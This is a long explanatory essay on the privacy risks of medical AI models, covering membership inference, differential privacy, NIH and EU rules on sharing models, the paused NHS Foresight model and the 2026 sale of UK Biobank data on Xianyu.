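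The genomic and hospital results both suggest that leakage depends heavily on the size of the training set. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) also found limited but measurable leakage in a model that answers clinical questions. The riskiest step may well come after the main training, when a hospital or patient group adapts a large model using data from a few hundred people with one disease.

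### When a leak does harm

The harm from a leak depends on what the attacker already knew and what the model adds. Someone who can supply the first 50 codes of a patient's record is probably a clinician, an insurer or a thief who already has the file. A leaked white-cell count is also much less serious than a leaked HIV diagnosis. Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend judging each model by where people will use it, since the same weakness matters less inside a hospital than on a public website.

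Membership attacks are also less accurate than their scores suggest. An attack that flags half of the people in a training set and 10% of everyone else has a score of about 0.7. In a town of 10,000 where 100 people are in the data, it would flag 50 of them and 990 others, so fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) goes further, arguing that such attacks are a genuine threat only under strict and often improbable conditions. A person can plausibly deny being in a dataset that samples the population, and membership in one that covers everyone reveals nothing new. The argument works well for a general collection like Apollo's, where membership shows only that someone once used a particular hospital system. It is weaker for an addiction clinic, as the review recognises, because membership reveals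 that someone was a patient there. An employer might also act on a strong suspicion alone.

Average scores can hide the patients most at risk. In a *Nature* study of medical AI, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) measured the success of membership attacks patient by patient. The number of patients whom attackers could identify with high success rose substantially with model size. Under-represented groups were disproportionately exposed, whether the researchers grouped patients by disease, race, insurance, sex or how their scans were taken. Nature Asia attributes this to these patients' more distinctive data. Patients with unusual records may therefore get the least accurate predictions and face the greatest privacy risk. Researchers do not yet know whether these patients are equally exposed to attacks that extract diagnoses.

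### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only common defence that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one person can affect the result of training. Take two training sets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that one of them includes a particular woman. A training method *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for every set *S* of models it might produce,

P[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × P[*M*(*D*′) is in *S*],

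and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ exchanged. Now suppose that someone studies the finished model to work out whether she was in the data. By Bayes' rule,

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(this model if she was in) / P(this model if she was not).

The definition caps the final fraction at e^*ε*, whatever method the attacker uses and whatever else they know.

| *ε* | Most the odds can rise | A 1% suspicion can become at most |
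|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 times | 17% |
| 8 | about 2,980 times | 97% |

At an *ε* of 1, differential privacy gives a patient strong protection. At an *ε* of 8, the guarantee allows an attacker to become nearly certain that her record was in the training data, although real attacks usually fall far short of that limit. A developer who advertises "differential privacy" without giving *ε* has therefore told patients very little. Methods for large models also usually allow a tiny probability, *δ*, that the guarantee fails.

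To achieve this, the developer modifies each training step. Software calculates the correction that each patient's record would make to the model's weights and shrinks any correction larger than a limit, *C*. It then adds the corrections together with random noise of typical size *σC*. In any one direction, *m* patients can move the total by at most *mC*, so their signal is at most *m*/*σ* times the noise. If *σ* is 10, a thousand patients with a common disease can produce a signal up to 100 times as large as the noise, but five patients with a rare disease can produce one at most half as large as the noise. More training steps average out some of the noise, but the developer must then add more at each step to keep the same *ε*.

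Better engineering can reduce this disadvantage for small groups but not eliminate it. Including the records of *k* people can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^(*kε*). For five patients with a rare disease and an *ε* of 0.1, that limit is e^0.5, or about 1.6. A model trained with their records must therefore be much like one trained without them, so it cannot have learned much about the disease from those records. The same formula implies weaker protection for families. At an *ε* of 1, the limit for four siblings together is e^4, or about 55. Nemecek and colleagues also cite work showing that the DNA relatives share weakens guarantees designed for unrelated records.

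Measured losses in accuracy from differential privacy vary widely. Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained a model on 193,311 chest X-rays and found that, with an *ε* of about 7.9, its average ranking score fell from roughly 0.90 to 0.87. The loss was not much greater for any particular age group or sex. In 2021, Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues tested private models on X-rays and on predicting death in hospital. Accuracy fell steeply as privacy became stricter, and the largest demographic groups had a disproportionate influence on the models' predictions. In an earlier test outside medicine, Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that differential privacy widened the accuracy gap between Black and white faces.

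Large datasets and a loose *ε* seem to keep the loss of accuracy tolerable for common conditions, but none of these studies shows this for a disease with a few dozen patients. Georg Kaissis, one of Knolle's co-authors, told the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2026) that the method makes small changes "that do not affect the model's calculations". That is too optimistic, especially for rare groups. The patients who lose the most accuracy under differential privacy are often the ones who most need its protection, and his team's findings are a good reason to accept some loss.

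### Moving the records, copying them or keeping the model in

Federated training, in which hospitals exchange model weights instead of records, loses little accuracy. Burkhart and colleagues found that simply averaging the weights worked nearly as well as pooling all the records, and that five to ten rounds of exchange produced most of the improvement. A more complex method of combining the weights did substantially worse. The bigger drawback was the preparation, because experts first had to convert each hospital's records to a common format.

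Federated training removes the risk of a breach of one central database, but the model can still memorise patient data. The final model has been trained on the same patients' data as a centrally trained one, and the weights sent between hospitals may reveal something about each hospital's patients. A project that needs protection from membership inference has to add differential privacy, despite its drawbacks.

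Sharing synthetic health records can still reveal data about real patients, because the models that generate the records are trained on real patients' data and can copy it. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026) compares four prominent generators. The developers of all four had tested whether someone could tell that a patient was in the training data, but each team represented patients differently and used a different rule for deciding who was in the data. One team discarded the order of events. Because the tests differed, a buyer cannot use the results to tell which generator is safest.

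Synthetic data can also underrepresent the patients whom researchers most want to study. EHRMamba2 produced uncommon codes less often than they occurred in the real records. A dataset made this way would contain too few cases of rare diseases, and a second model trained on it would learn even less about them. Pushing the generator to reproduce rare cases faithfully would make it more likely to copy real patients' records.

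Keeping the model in a secure data environment, as NHS England did with Foresight, does not reduce its accuracy. The custodian can check who sends queries and limit how many they send. Outsiders who can query the model can still attempt membership inference, so the custodian has to control the model's answers as well as access to its weights. However, other hospitals must connect to the platform to benefit, and independent researchers cannot freely test or improve the model. A company may also refuse to build a product that it cannot take out of the environment.

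None of these defences prevents ordinary breaches, which are often a simpler way to get sensitive information, according to a 2026 paper by Tonekaboni and colleagues. For example, the UK Biobank records offered for sale in 2026 came from people with approved access, not a model.

### NIH's pause on sharing models

NIH has applied the strictest of these approaches to American genomic data. Researchers who want genomes from its controlled-access databases must get approval and agree not to pass the data on. On 28 March 2025, NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) extended that agreement to generative models trained on the data by classing them, including their weights, as "Data Derivatives".

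Approved researchers may still train such models if NIH has approved the use. They may share the weights only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not paste controlled data into public AI tools. They must delete the model when the project closes, even if they have published results from it, although they can apply to renew an expiring project.

Two months later, in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), NIH described these limits as a temporary pause. It asked for advice by 16 July on the risk of leakage and technical ways to reduce it, and promised guidance on how researchers could keep and share models. NIH has since published the responses.

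In December 2025, NIH published a draft policy that would require controlled access for genomes, personal health data, scans of the face or head and several other kinds of data (NIH, 2025). Researchers could share these data openly only in limited cases, such as when participants had explicitly consented to open sharing and their institution judged the risk very low. The draft would also require consent for genomic data from samples collected after 2015, and would not accept an opt-out as consent. It contained no rules for generative models.

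A researcher can upload a partial set of someone's genetic variants to an imputation server, which estimates the missing ones by comparison with a reference panel of other people's genomes. The researcher gets the estimates but never sees the panel. NIH's draft asked whether approved users should be able to run their own servers if they protected them against attack, met NIH's security standards, and had a federal agency to fund or operate them. A generative model could work in much the same way, with outsiders sending queries without receiving the weights. The draft did not suggest this, and its question about imputation servers was the closest it came.

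NIH received 142 comments by the March 2026 deadline. The American Society of Human Genetics asked NIH to specify when AI systems may be trained on controlled data, and to have experts test the security of imputation servers by attacking them before the servers hold such data. The American Medical Informatics Association urged NIH to support AI development inside controlled-access environments (AMIA, 2026). In August, NIH's *Artificial Intelligence* policy page still had no guidance on sharing models trained on these genomes. No final policy appears to have followed, so the temporary pause has probably lasted more than 18 months.

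The delay is becoming harder to defend, because in October 2026 NIH (2026) announced that it was working with the Department of Energy and the research organisation Biohub to prepare data for very large predictive models of biology. The pause also has an odd scope, because it covers only generative models. Knolle told Physics World (*Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, 2026) that he planned to study generative models next, so his evidence of unequal risk comes from other kinds of models.

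### Europe's test for an anonymous model

In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said regulators should assess case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. It rejected the argument that such models are always anonymous because they consist only of numbers. A model counts as anonymous if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model itself, or obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

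A developer who claims a model is anonymous has to document the selection and preparation of the data, the training process, and how the model withstood attacks. If the model fails the anonymity test, the GDPR applies to its weights, and anyone who holds or shares them needs a legal basis. If it passes, the GDPR generally doesn't apply to using the model, but it still covers any new patient data that users put into it.

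NIH's rule is much easier to apply, but it treats a model that memorised nothing the same as one that memorised everyone. The Board's test rewards developers who protect patients and prove it, but it sets no number for "insignificant". The EU's AI Act sets no threshold for memorisation either, as Tonekaboni and colleagues noted in a 2026 paper. Stibbe and colleagues' large model could be hard to judge, because its depression results support a claim of anonymity while its 0.549 on random labels shows that it retained something. A regulator could reasonably call that insignificant on average, but given Knolle's findings, it should also ask for the results for the most exposed patients.

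The European Health Data Space lets users download only non-personal data from its secure environment, so many European health models will be able to leave it only if they don't count as personal data. From 2029, a developer who wants to take a trained model out will probably have to show that it passes the European Data Protection Board's test for anonymity.

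## Two large systems tested, 2025 and 2026

Two of Britain's largest secure data environments had serious problems in 2025 and 2026. Researchers working in NHS England's environment trained an AI model called Foresight partly on records that family doctors had supplied for COVID-19 research, and the doctors' leaders said they had not known about it. UK Biobank's volunteers had agreed to let scientists around the world use their data, but in April 2026 some of it appeared for sale on a Chinese website.

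### Foresight and the case for it

Foresight's developers, at King's College London and University College London, started with a much smaller model. They trained it on data from 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital, according to their slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025). King's College London reports that they trialled an early version in two NHS trusts and published the results in *The Lancet Digital Health*.

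The national version, like other health-record models, predicts the next event in a patient's history. *Foresight-SDE*, by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, reports 51 million patients and 13 billion events, or about 255 events per patient. These figures differ from the 57 million people and 10 billion events in the public announcement. The model's vocabulary has about 40,000 entries, including diagnoses, operations and medicines. To train the model, the team had to set up the first cluster of graphics processors inside NHS England's environment. They hoped to use the model to forecast demand for care, identify patients at high risk and simulate clinical trials.

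Their main argument for using everyone's records was coverage. In pharmaphorum's *AI trained on NHS data 'may predict ill health in advance'*, Chris Tomlinson, one of the researchers, argued that a model meant to benefit patients with every condition needs training data that includes those conditions. A disease that affects one person in 100,000, for example, would appear only about 15 times among 1.5 million patients but 570 times among 57 million. The British Heart Foundation, whose name is on the data centre that arranged access, expected the model to help prevent heart attacks and strokes.

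The researchers kept the model and its predictions in NHS England's environment and gave the companies that supplied the computing no influence over the research questions. Luc Rocher, a researcher outside the project, welcomed the privacy measures, according to pharmaphorum.

### Permission for COVID-19 research

In 2020, NHS England began collecting GP records on the understanding that they were only for COVID-19 research. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charity, obtained access for an umbrella project on COVID-19 and cardiovascular disease. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to regulators, describes how the project came to link 49 datasets. A board at HDR UK's data centre decided which studies could go ahead under this project, usually within about a month. Foresight started as one of these studies in 2023.

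NHS England's published procedure also required a professional group, with members from the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), to review requests for GP data. That group discussed the umbrella project in June 2020 and July 2021. medConfidential searched the public minutes and found no sign that the group, or NHS England's own data advisers, had reviewed Foresight before researchers trained it. HDR UK had in effect received broad consent from an institution, which raised the familiar question of whether an approval given in 2020 covered a kind of model that nobody had proposed at the time.

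It is reasonable to ask whether Foresight was COVID-19 research at all. The team tested its predictions of "direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes". A model needs to learn about diabetes to predict how an infection will affect someone who has it, and the pandemic delayed care for almost every disease. But the training would have been the same if nobody had intended to study COVID-19, and the finished model could predict a heart attack unrelated to the virus. Restricting a foundation model to one purpose can limit which tests people run and how they use the results, but it hardly limits what the model learns.

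medConfidential complains that the publicity barely mentioned the COVID-19 limit. The researchers did not hide it, since their slides include it and so does Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes*. However, King's College London presented the model as a step towards preventive care "at scale", which a GP who had supplied records for a pandemic could fairly find surprising.

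Patients who objected at their GP practice kept their GP records out of the training set, but their hospital visits and vaccinations could still be included, ZME Science reported. The National Data Opt-out had no effect because it exempts pandemic work, an exception medConfidential accepts for genuine pandemic projects. The argument over purpose therefore also determines whether NHS England could use the exception to override the objections of about 3.5 million people.

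These records would be hard to describe as anonymised, so NHS England could not easily have argued instead that the opt-out does not cover anonymised data. medConfidential gives the example of a woman with three children. The dates she gave birth are almost certainly unique, and anyone who recognised them could read every other diagnosis linked to them.

### The pause and the regulator

The researchers announced Foresight in May 2025. The BMA and the RCGP said they had not known that anyone was using the pandemic GP data to train an AI model, and NHS England paused the project, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. The 5 June minutes of NHS England's advisers, as medConfidential summarises them, record a second decision, to end the arrangement under which HDR UK approved its own studies. A week later the advisers reviewed the studies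 that HDR UK had approved but that had not yet started, and declined to support most of them, so the weakness in the approval process extended well beyond one AI model.

The BMA complained to the data protection regulator, the ICO, and medConfidential sent its own complaint in July. The only detailed account of the outcome is in medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, which is openly hostile to HDR UK. On this account, the ICO found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules. But it held that NHS England, not HDR UK, was legally responsible for the data, so the complaint against HDR UK lapsed. The ICO also accepted that Foresight was a COVID-19 project because NHS England had accepted HDR UK's assurance that it was.

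If that is right, no independent body tested the claim that the permission depended on. The ICO's reasoning does not seem to be public. When someone asked for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, the ICO withheld part of it, according to its log entry *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025).

### The August 2026 preprint

The researchers published a preprint about the model, now called Foresight-E, in August 2026. In passages that medConfidential quotes, they say they had trained several versions before the pause, including one on the full training set, and had calculated some overall performance measures. They had not yet asked NHS England to check any of these results for release, so outsiders cannot tell how well the largest health model trained in Britain works.

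medConfidential asks how the project could have announced success without any checked results. The criticism is fair to NHS England, whose case study claimed that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits". It is less fair to the press release, which mostly described what the model "could" do. medConfidential also accuses the researchers of wanting to use the model on patients without regulatory oversight, but the preprint's closing passage calls for clinical evaluation "to generate evidence for regulatory approval".

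The criticism of the approval process is stronger. The preprint credits one of its authors, a former senior HDR UK scientist, with coordinating approvals and access to the data. The people who wanted the model were too close to the people who approved it for patients to treat the approval as an independent check. However, the preprint does not prove medConfidential's allegation that this scientist made the decision alone.

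According to medConfidential, a new government direction in 2026 allowed other uses of the pandemic GP data. This makes a similar project easier to authorise, but it does not show that the earlier training was within the rules. medConfidential still described Foresight as paused after the preprint appeared.

Later projects may go through the Health Data Research Service, a new body separate from the similarly named HDR UK. The government announced it in April 2025 as a single place for researchers to apply for NHS data, with a budget of up to £600 million. medConfidential (2026) thinks the service "could be good", but its *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) points out that the funding lasts only five years. A model trained through the service could easily outlast it, so someone else would need to be responsible for the weights from the start.

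### UK Biobank data for sale

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that its participants' data was for sale on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Nearly all offered either help with analysis or statistics that anyone could download for free, but three seemed to offer records of individual participants. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) describes what the charity learned about each of the three.

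The first listing advertised tables covering all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses. UK Biobank staff posed as a buyer, and the seller sent screenshots. UK Biobank can match a dataset to the project that received it, so staff traced the data to the Second Xiangya Hospital. The lead researcher there confirmed that a postgraduate outside the project had used a colleague's login to export the data.

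The second case is still partly unexplained. A screenshot in the listing matched a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The lead researcher in Beijing contacted the seller and examined the dataset on offer, which matched a different project, at the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. UK Biobank banned the first two hospitals but may reconsider the bans when the investigation ends.

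In the third case, a contractor working for UK Biobank obtained a sample, which staff linked to Tongji Hospital. The lead researcher said a temporary employee had gained access through a registered colleague's account. UK Biobank banned the hospital, as it had banned the Second Xiangya Hospital. It also received an anonymous report about MUMDATA, a Chinese data-training company, but could not link the sample it was given to a project.

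Alibaba removed the listings after the British and Chinese governments became involved. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, but this is not very reassuring because the Oversight Committee acknowledges that it relied heavily on what the hospitals reported and does not know who the sellers were working for. At least one seller supplied real participant data to UK Biobank's contractor, so others could have obtained it the same way. The ICO is looking into whether a third party committed a crime.

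### How the data left the platform

Between 2012 and 2024, UK Biobank let approved researchers download de-identified data to their own computers. Researchers had to keep the data secure and delete it when their projects ended. The charity opened a cloud platform to all researchers in 2021, mainly because whole genomes were too large to download, and in 2024 it made the platform the normal way to use all its data.

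After that change, software blocked researchers from downloading UK Biobank's original files. They could still download their own results, which journals require them to publish, but nothing checked whether a file of "results" was in fact a table of participants. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases someone altered the data and then exported it as their own work. The platform's operator monitored for unusual downloads only after they had happened.

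UK Biobank knew about this gap. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government that GP records would stay off the platform until an output check was in place, but it left its other data there without one. An output check, or "airlock", holds each file until a person or a program confirms that it contains no individual records. UK Biobank estimated that manual checks would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it planned an automated system, which it expected to finish in 2027.

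An airlock will not recover the older copies. Researchers on more than 4,000 projects had received downloads by 2024, and about 1,200 of those projects were still running in April 2026. Around 700 institutions had failed to confirm that they had deleted the data after their agreements ended. Some researchers have also accidentally posted participants' data on the code-sharing site GitHub.

### What participants did

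About a week passed before UK Biobank's full board learned of the listings, and most participants learned of them from the news. A minister told Parliament about them on 23 April. UK Biobank emailed about 313,000 people over four days from 28 April, then posted letters to another 112,000 for whom it had no working email address. The Oversight Committee found that this delay angered participants more than anything else.

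By 22 May, 276 people had asked to withdraw from UK Biobank. Of these, 158 had confirmed, nine had changed their minds and the rest were undecided. The 158 were about one in 2,700 of the people UK Biobank could contact, and most of them chose "no further use", the strictest option. Earlier press reports about insurers had led to 31 withdrawals, and reports about Chinese researchers had led to 166.

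These numbers suggest that most volunteers still support the project, but they are an imperfect measure of trust. Withdrawing could not bring back data that someone had already copied, and the dynamic consent studies found that people rarely change their settings even when they can.

UK Biobank told participants that nobody is known to have been re-identified in 14 years without their own cooperation. The rate it gives, less than one in 500,000, counts only known cases, and someone who identified a participant for a bad purpose would be unlikely to report it. The committee chair wrote in a covering letter that researchers receive no "indirectly identifiable information", but the committee accepts that a determined person could combine the data with public sources to identify someone.

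As a precaution, UK Biobank withholds rare occupations and doctors' free-text notes, blurs faces in brain scans and normally gives locations only to the nearest square kilometre. The committee still found a "lack of hard evidence" about the remaining risk and wants new research that accounts for the latest AI models.

### The closed platform

UK Biobank shut the platform on 23 April, at the government's request, and stopped all running analyses. It emailed 28,582 researchers to say they could expect access again in early May. The Oversight Committee later called that unrealistic and required the platform to stay closed until UK Biobank could check outputs, probably by hand at first. The Department of Health and Social Care was due to issue further standards for secure data environments.

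Researchers reported missed or threatened deadlines for theses, conferences and funded projects. UK Biobank covered their storage charges and the cost of the interrupted analyses. It called the financial effect on itself serious but did not estimate the total loss to research. Complaints were fairly few, with 97 messages about the incident in the first two weeks, against about 750 on all subjects in a normal week. That number probably understates the harm, because a doctoral student who has lost two months gains little by sending a support request.

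The closure also affected teams unevenly. Those that had moved to the platform, as UK Biobank wanted, lost access to their data, while those with older downloads could presumably keep working, although their copies were harder to control.

The committee made nine recommendations:

1. Staff should report serious incidents to a standing committee of the board within 24 hours.
2. UK Biobank should be able to contact all participants on the same day.
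3. An outside firm should review the security of its systems.
4. UK Biobank should review how it grants and monitors access, including tougher penalties for researchers.
5. A new in-house security team should look for misuse and leaked data.
6. Researchers should delete old downloads, with audits to check that they have.
7. The platform should prevent any export of individual records.
8. UK Biobank and similar projects should commission research on re-identification.
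9. The board should reconsider how much risk it will accept.

UK Biobank's chief executive promised participants that the organisation would carry out all of them (Collins, 2026). The seventh addresses the immediate cause. The sixth will be the hardest to carry out, because an auditor who inspects a hospital's servers still cannot prove that nobody kept a copy at home.

The committee was not fully independent. Its chair also led UK Biobank's audit and information governance committees, and another member chaired the committee that approves access. The review committee's findings are critical enough to be credible, and it did appoint an outside risk expert, but participants might reasonably have preferred an outside chair.

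### What other arrangements would have changed

Foresight's data stayed where it was supposed to, as far as anyone has reported, but the authority to use it was in doubt. UK Biobank's participants had consented to health research by approved scientists, and the hospitals' projects had approval, but UK Biobank could not control the data after granting access. Better consent would therefore have helped Foresight more than UK Biobank.

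Dynamic consent would have helped mainly by giving people notice. medConfidential wants the NHS App to show patients every project that uses their data. With such a system, patients and GPs could have learned about Foresight in 2023 and objected before training began. But a stored preference for "COVID-19 research only" would not have kept anyone's data out, because HDR UK maintained that Foresight was COVID-19 research.

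Dynamic consent could have let UK Biobank participants refuse to share data with particular countries or kinds of institution. This would have kept the records of those who refused out of the files on sale, but not anyone else's. A consent app might also have let UK Biobank warn more people on the first day.

A data trust would have given the patients whose data trained Foresight a decision-maker with no stake in the model. The GPs' advisory group was the nearest equivalent, but HDR UK's umbrella approval let the project go ahead without the group. Trustees would have needed control over the computer system as well as a right to be consulted.

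UK Biobank's trustees already had legal duties to the charity, and its managers ranked the loss of data as their greatest strategic risk. Trustees who owed a duty directly to participants might have paid for manual checks sooner, for fear of being sued over a gap they knew about, but they would still have had to choose between hiring 80 people and making researchers wait.

Collective authority is harder to apply to the population of England, whose only representative body comparable to a tribal council is its government. Two cabinet ministers praised Foresight when it was announced, so a collective decision might well have favoured it, but the decision would at least have been public and voters could have challenged it.

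Possession is the part of collective rights most relevant to UK Biobank. Under the Native BioData Consortium's plan, as on UK Biobank's platform, researchers work inside a controlled space. The events of April 2026 show that, whoever owns the servers, such a space gives little protection if users can take files out unchecked.

### Checking a model before it leaves

An output check works best on tables and charts. A reviewer can see whether a table has one row per patient or a cell describes so few people that someone might recognise them. UK Biobank advises researchers to round small numbers to at least the nearest five and to include at least 100 participants in each cell of a public statistics browser. No similar rule exists for model weights, which have no rows or cells to inspect.

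The Oversight Committee saw a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on UK Biobank data to reproduce participants' records, and asked for an urgent review. Recent audits found only slight memorisation in one large health-record model, so the committee's view may be too pessimistic for models trained carefully on many people, but it is the right assumption for a custodian who has not yet tested a model.

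A model's file size gives a rough first test of how much training data it could have memorized, because it cannot store more information than its weights can hold. Delphi-2M's weights come to about 22 bytes for each person in its training data. That is far too little to store everyone's history, though the model could still hold a few unusual ones. Foresight's training data has 40,000 possible codes, so each event needs about two bytes, and the 13 billion events would fill roughly 25 gigabytes before compression. medConfidential says the model is several gigabytes, which in principle leaves room for a substantial share of the records.

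Honest researchers can run memorisation tests and send the results with their weights, but this would not stop someone like the people who exported UK Biobank's data. A dishonest user could overtrain a model until it reproduced patients' records, then describe the file as a research result. To guard against this, the custodian could require all training to use code it has inspected, and run the memorisation tests itself. That would take far more time than checking a table, and UK Biobank's estimate of 80 staff was for checking ordinary outputs.

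medConfidential would avoid the problem by letting researchers take out new knowledge but never large models. Researchers could report that a drug works better for certain patients, for example, and other doctors could check the claim. This is a good rule for research that ends in a finding. It suits Foresight less well, because much of the value of a prediction model lies in using it on new patients. If hospitals queried it inside the environment instead, the NHS would have to run it as a reliable clinical service, which is a much larger job than hosting research.

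Checks on the platform also don't cover models trained elsewhere. medConfidential puts UK Biobank's main tables at about 20 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop. Anyone who kept an old download, or obtained a copy through Xianyu, could train a model on it without asking UK Biobank.
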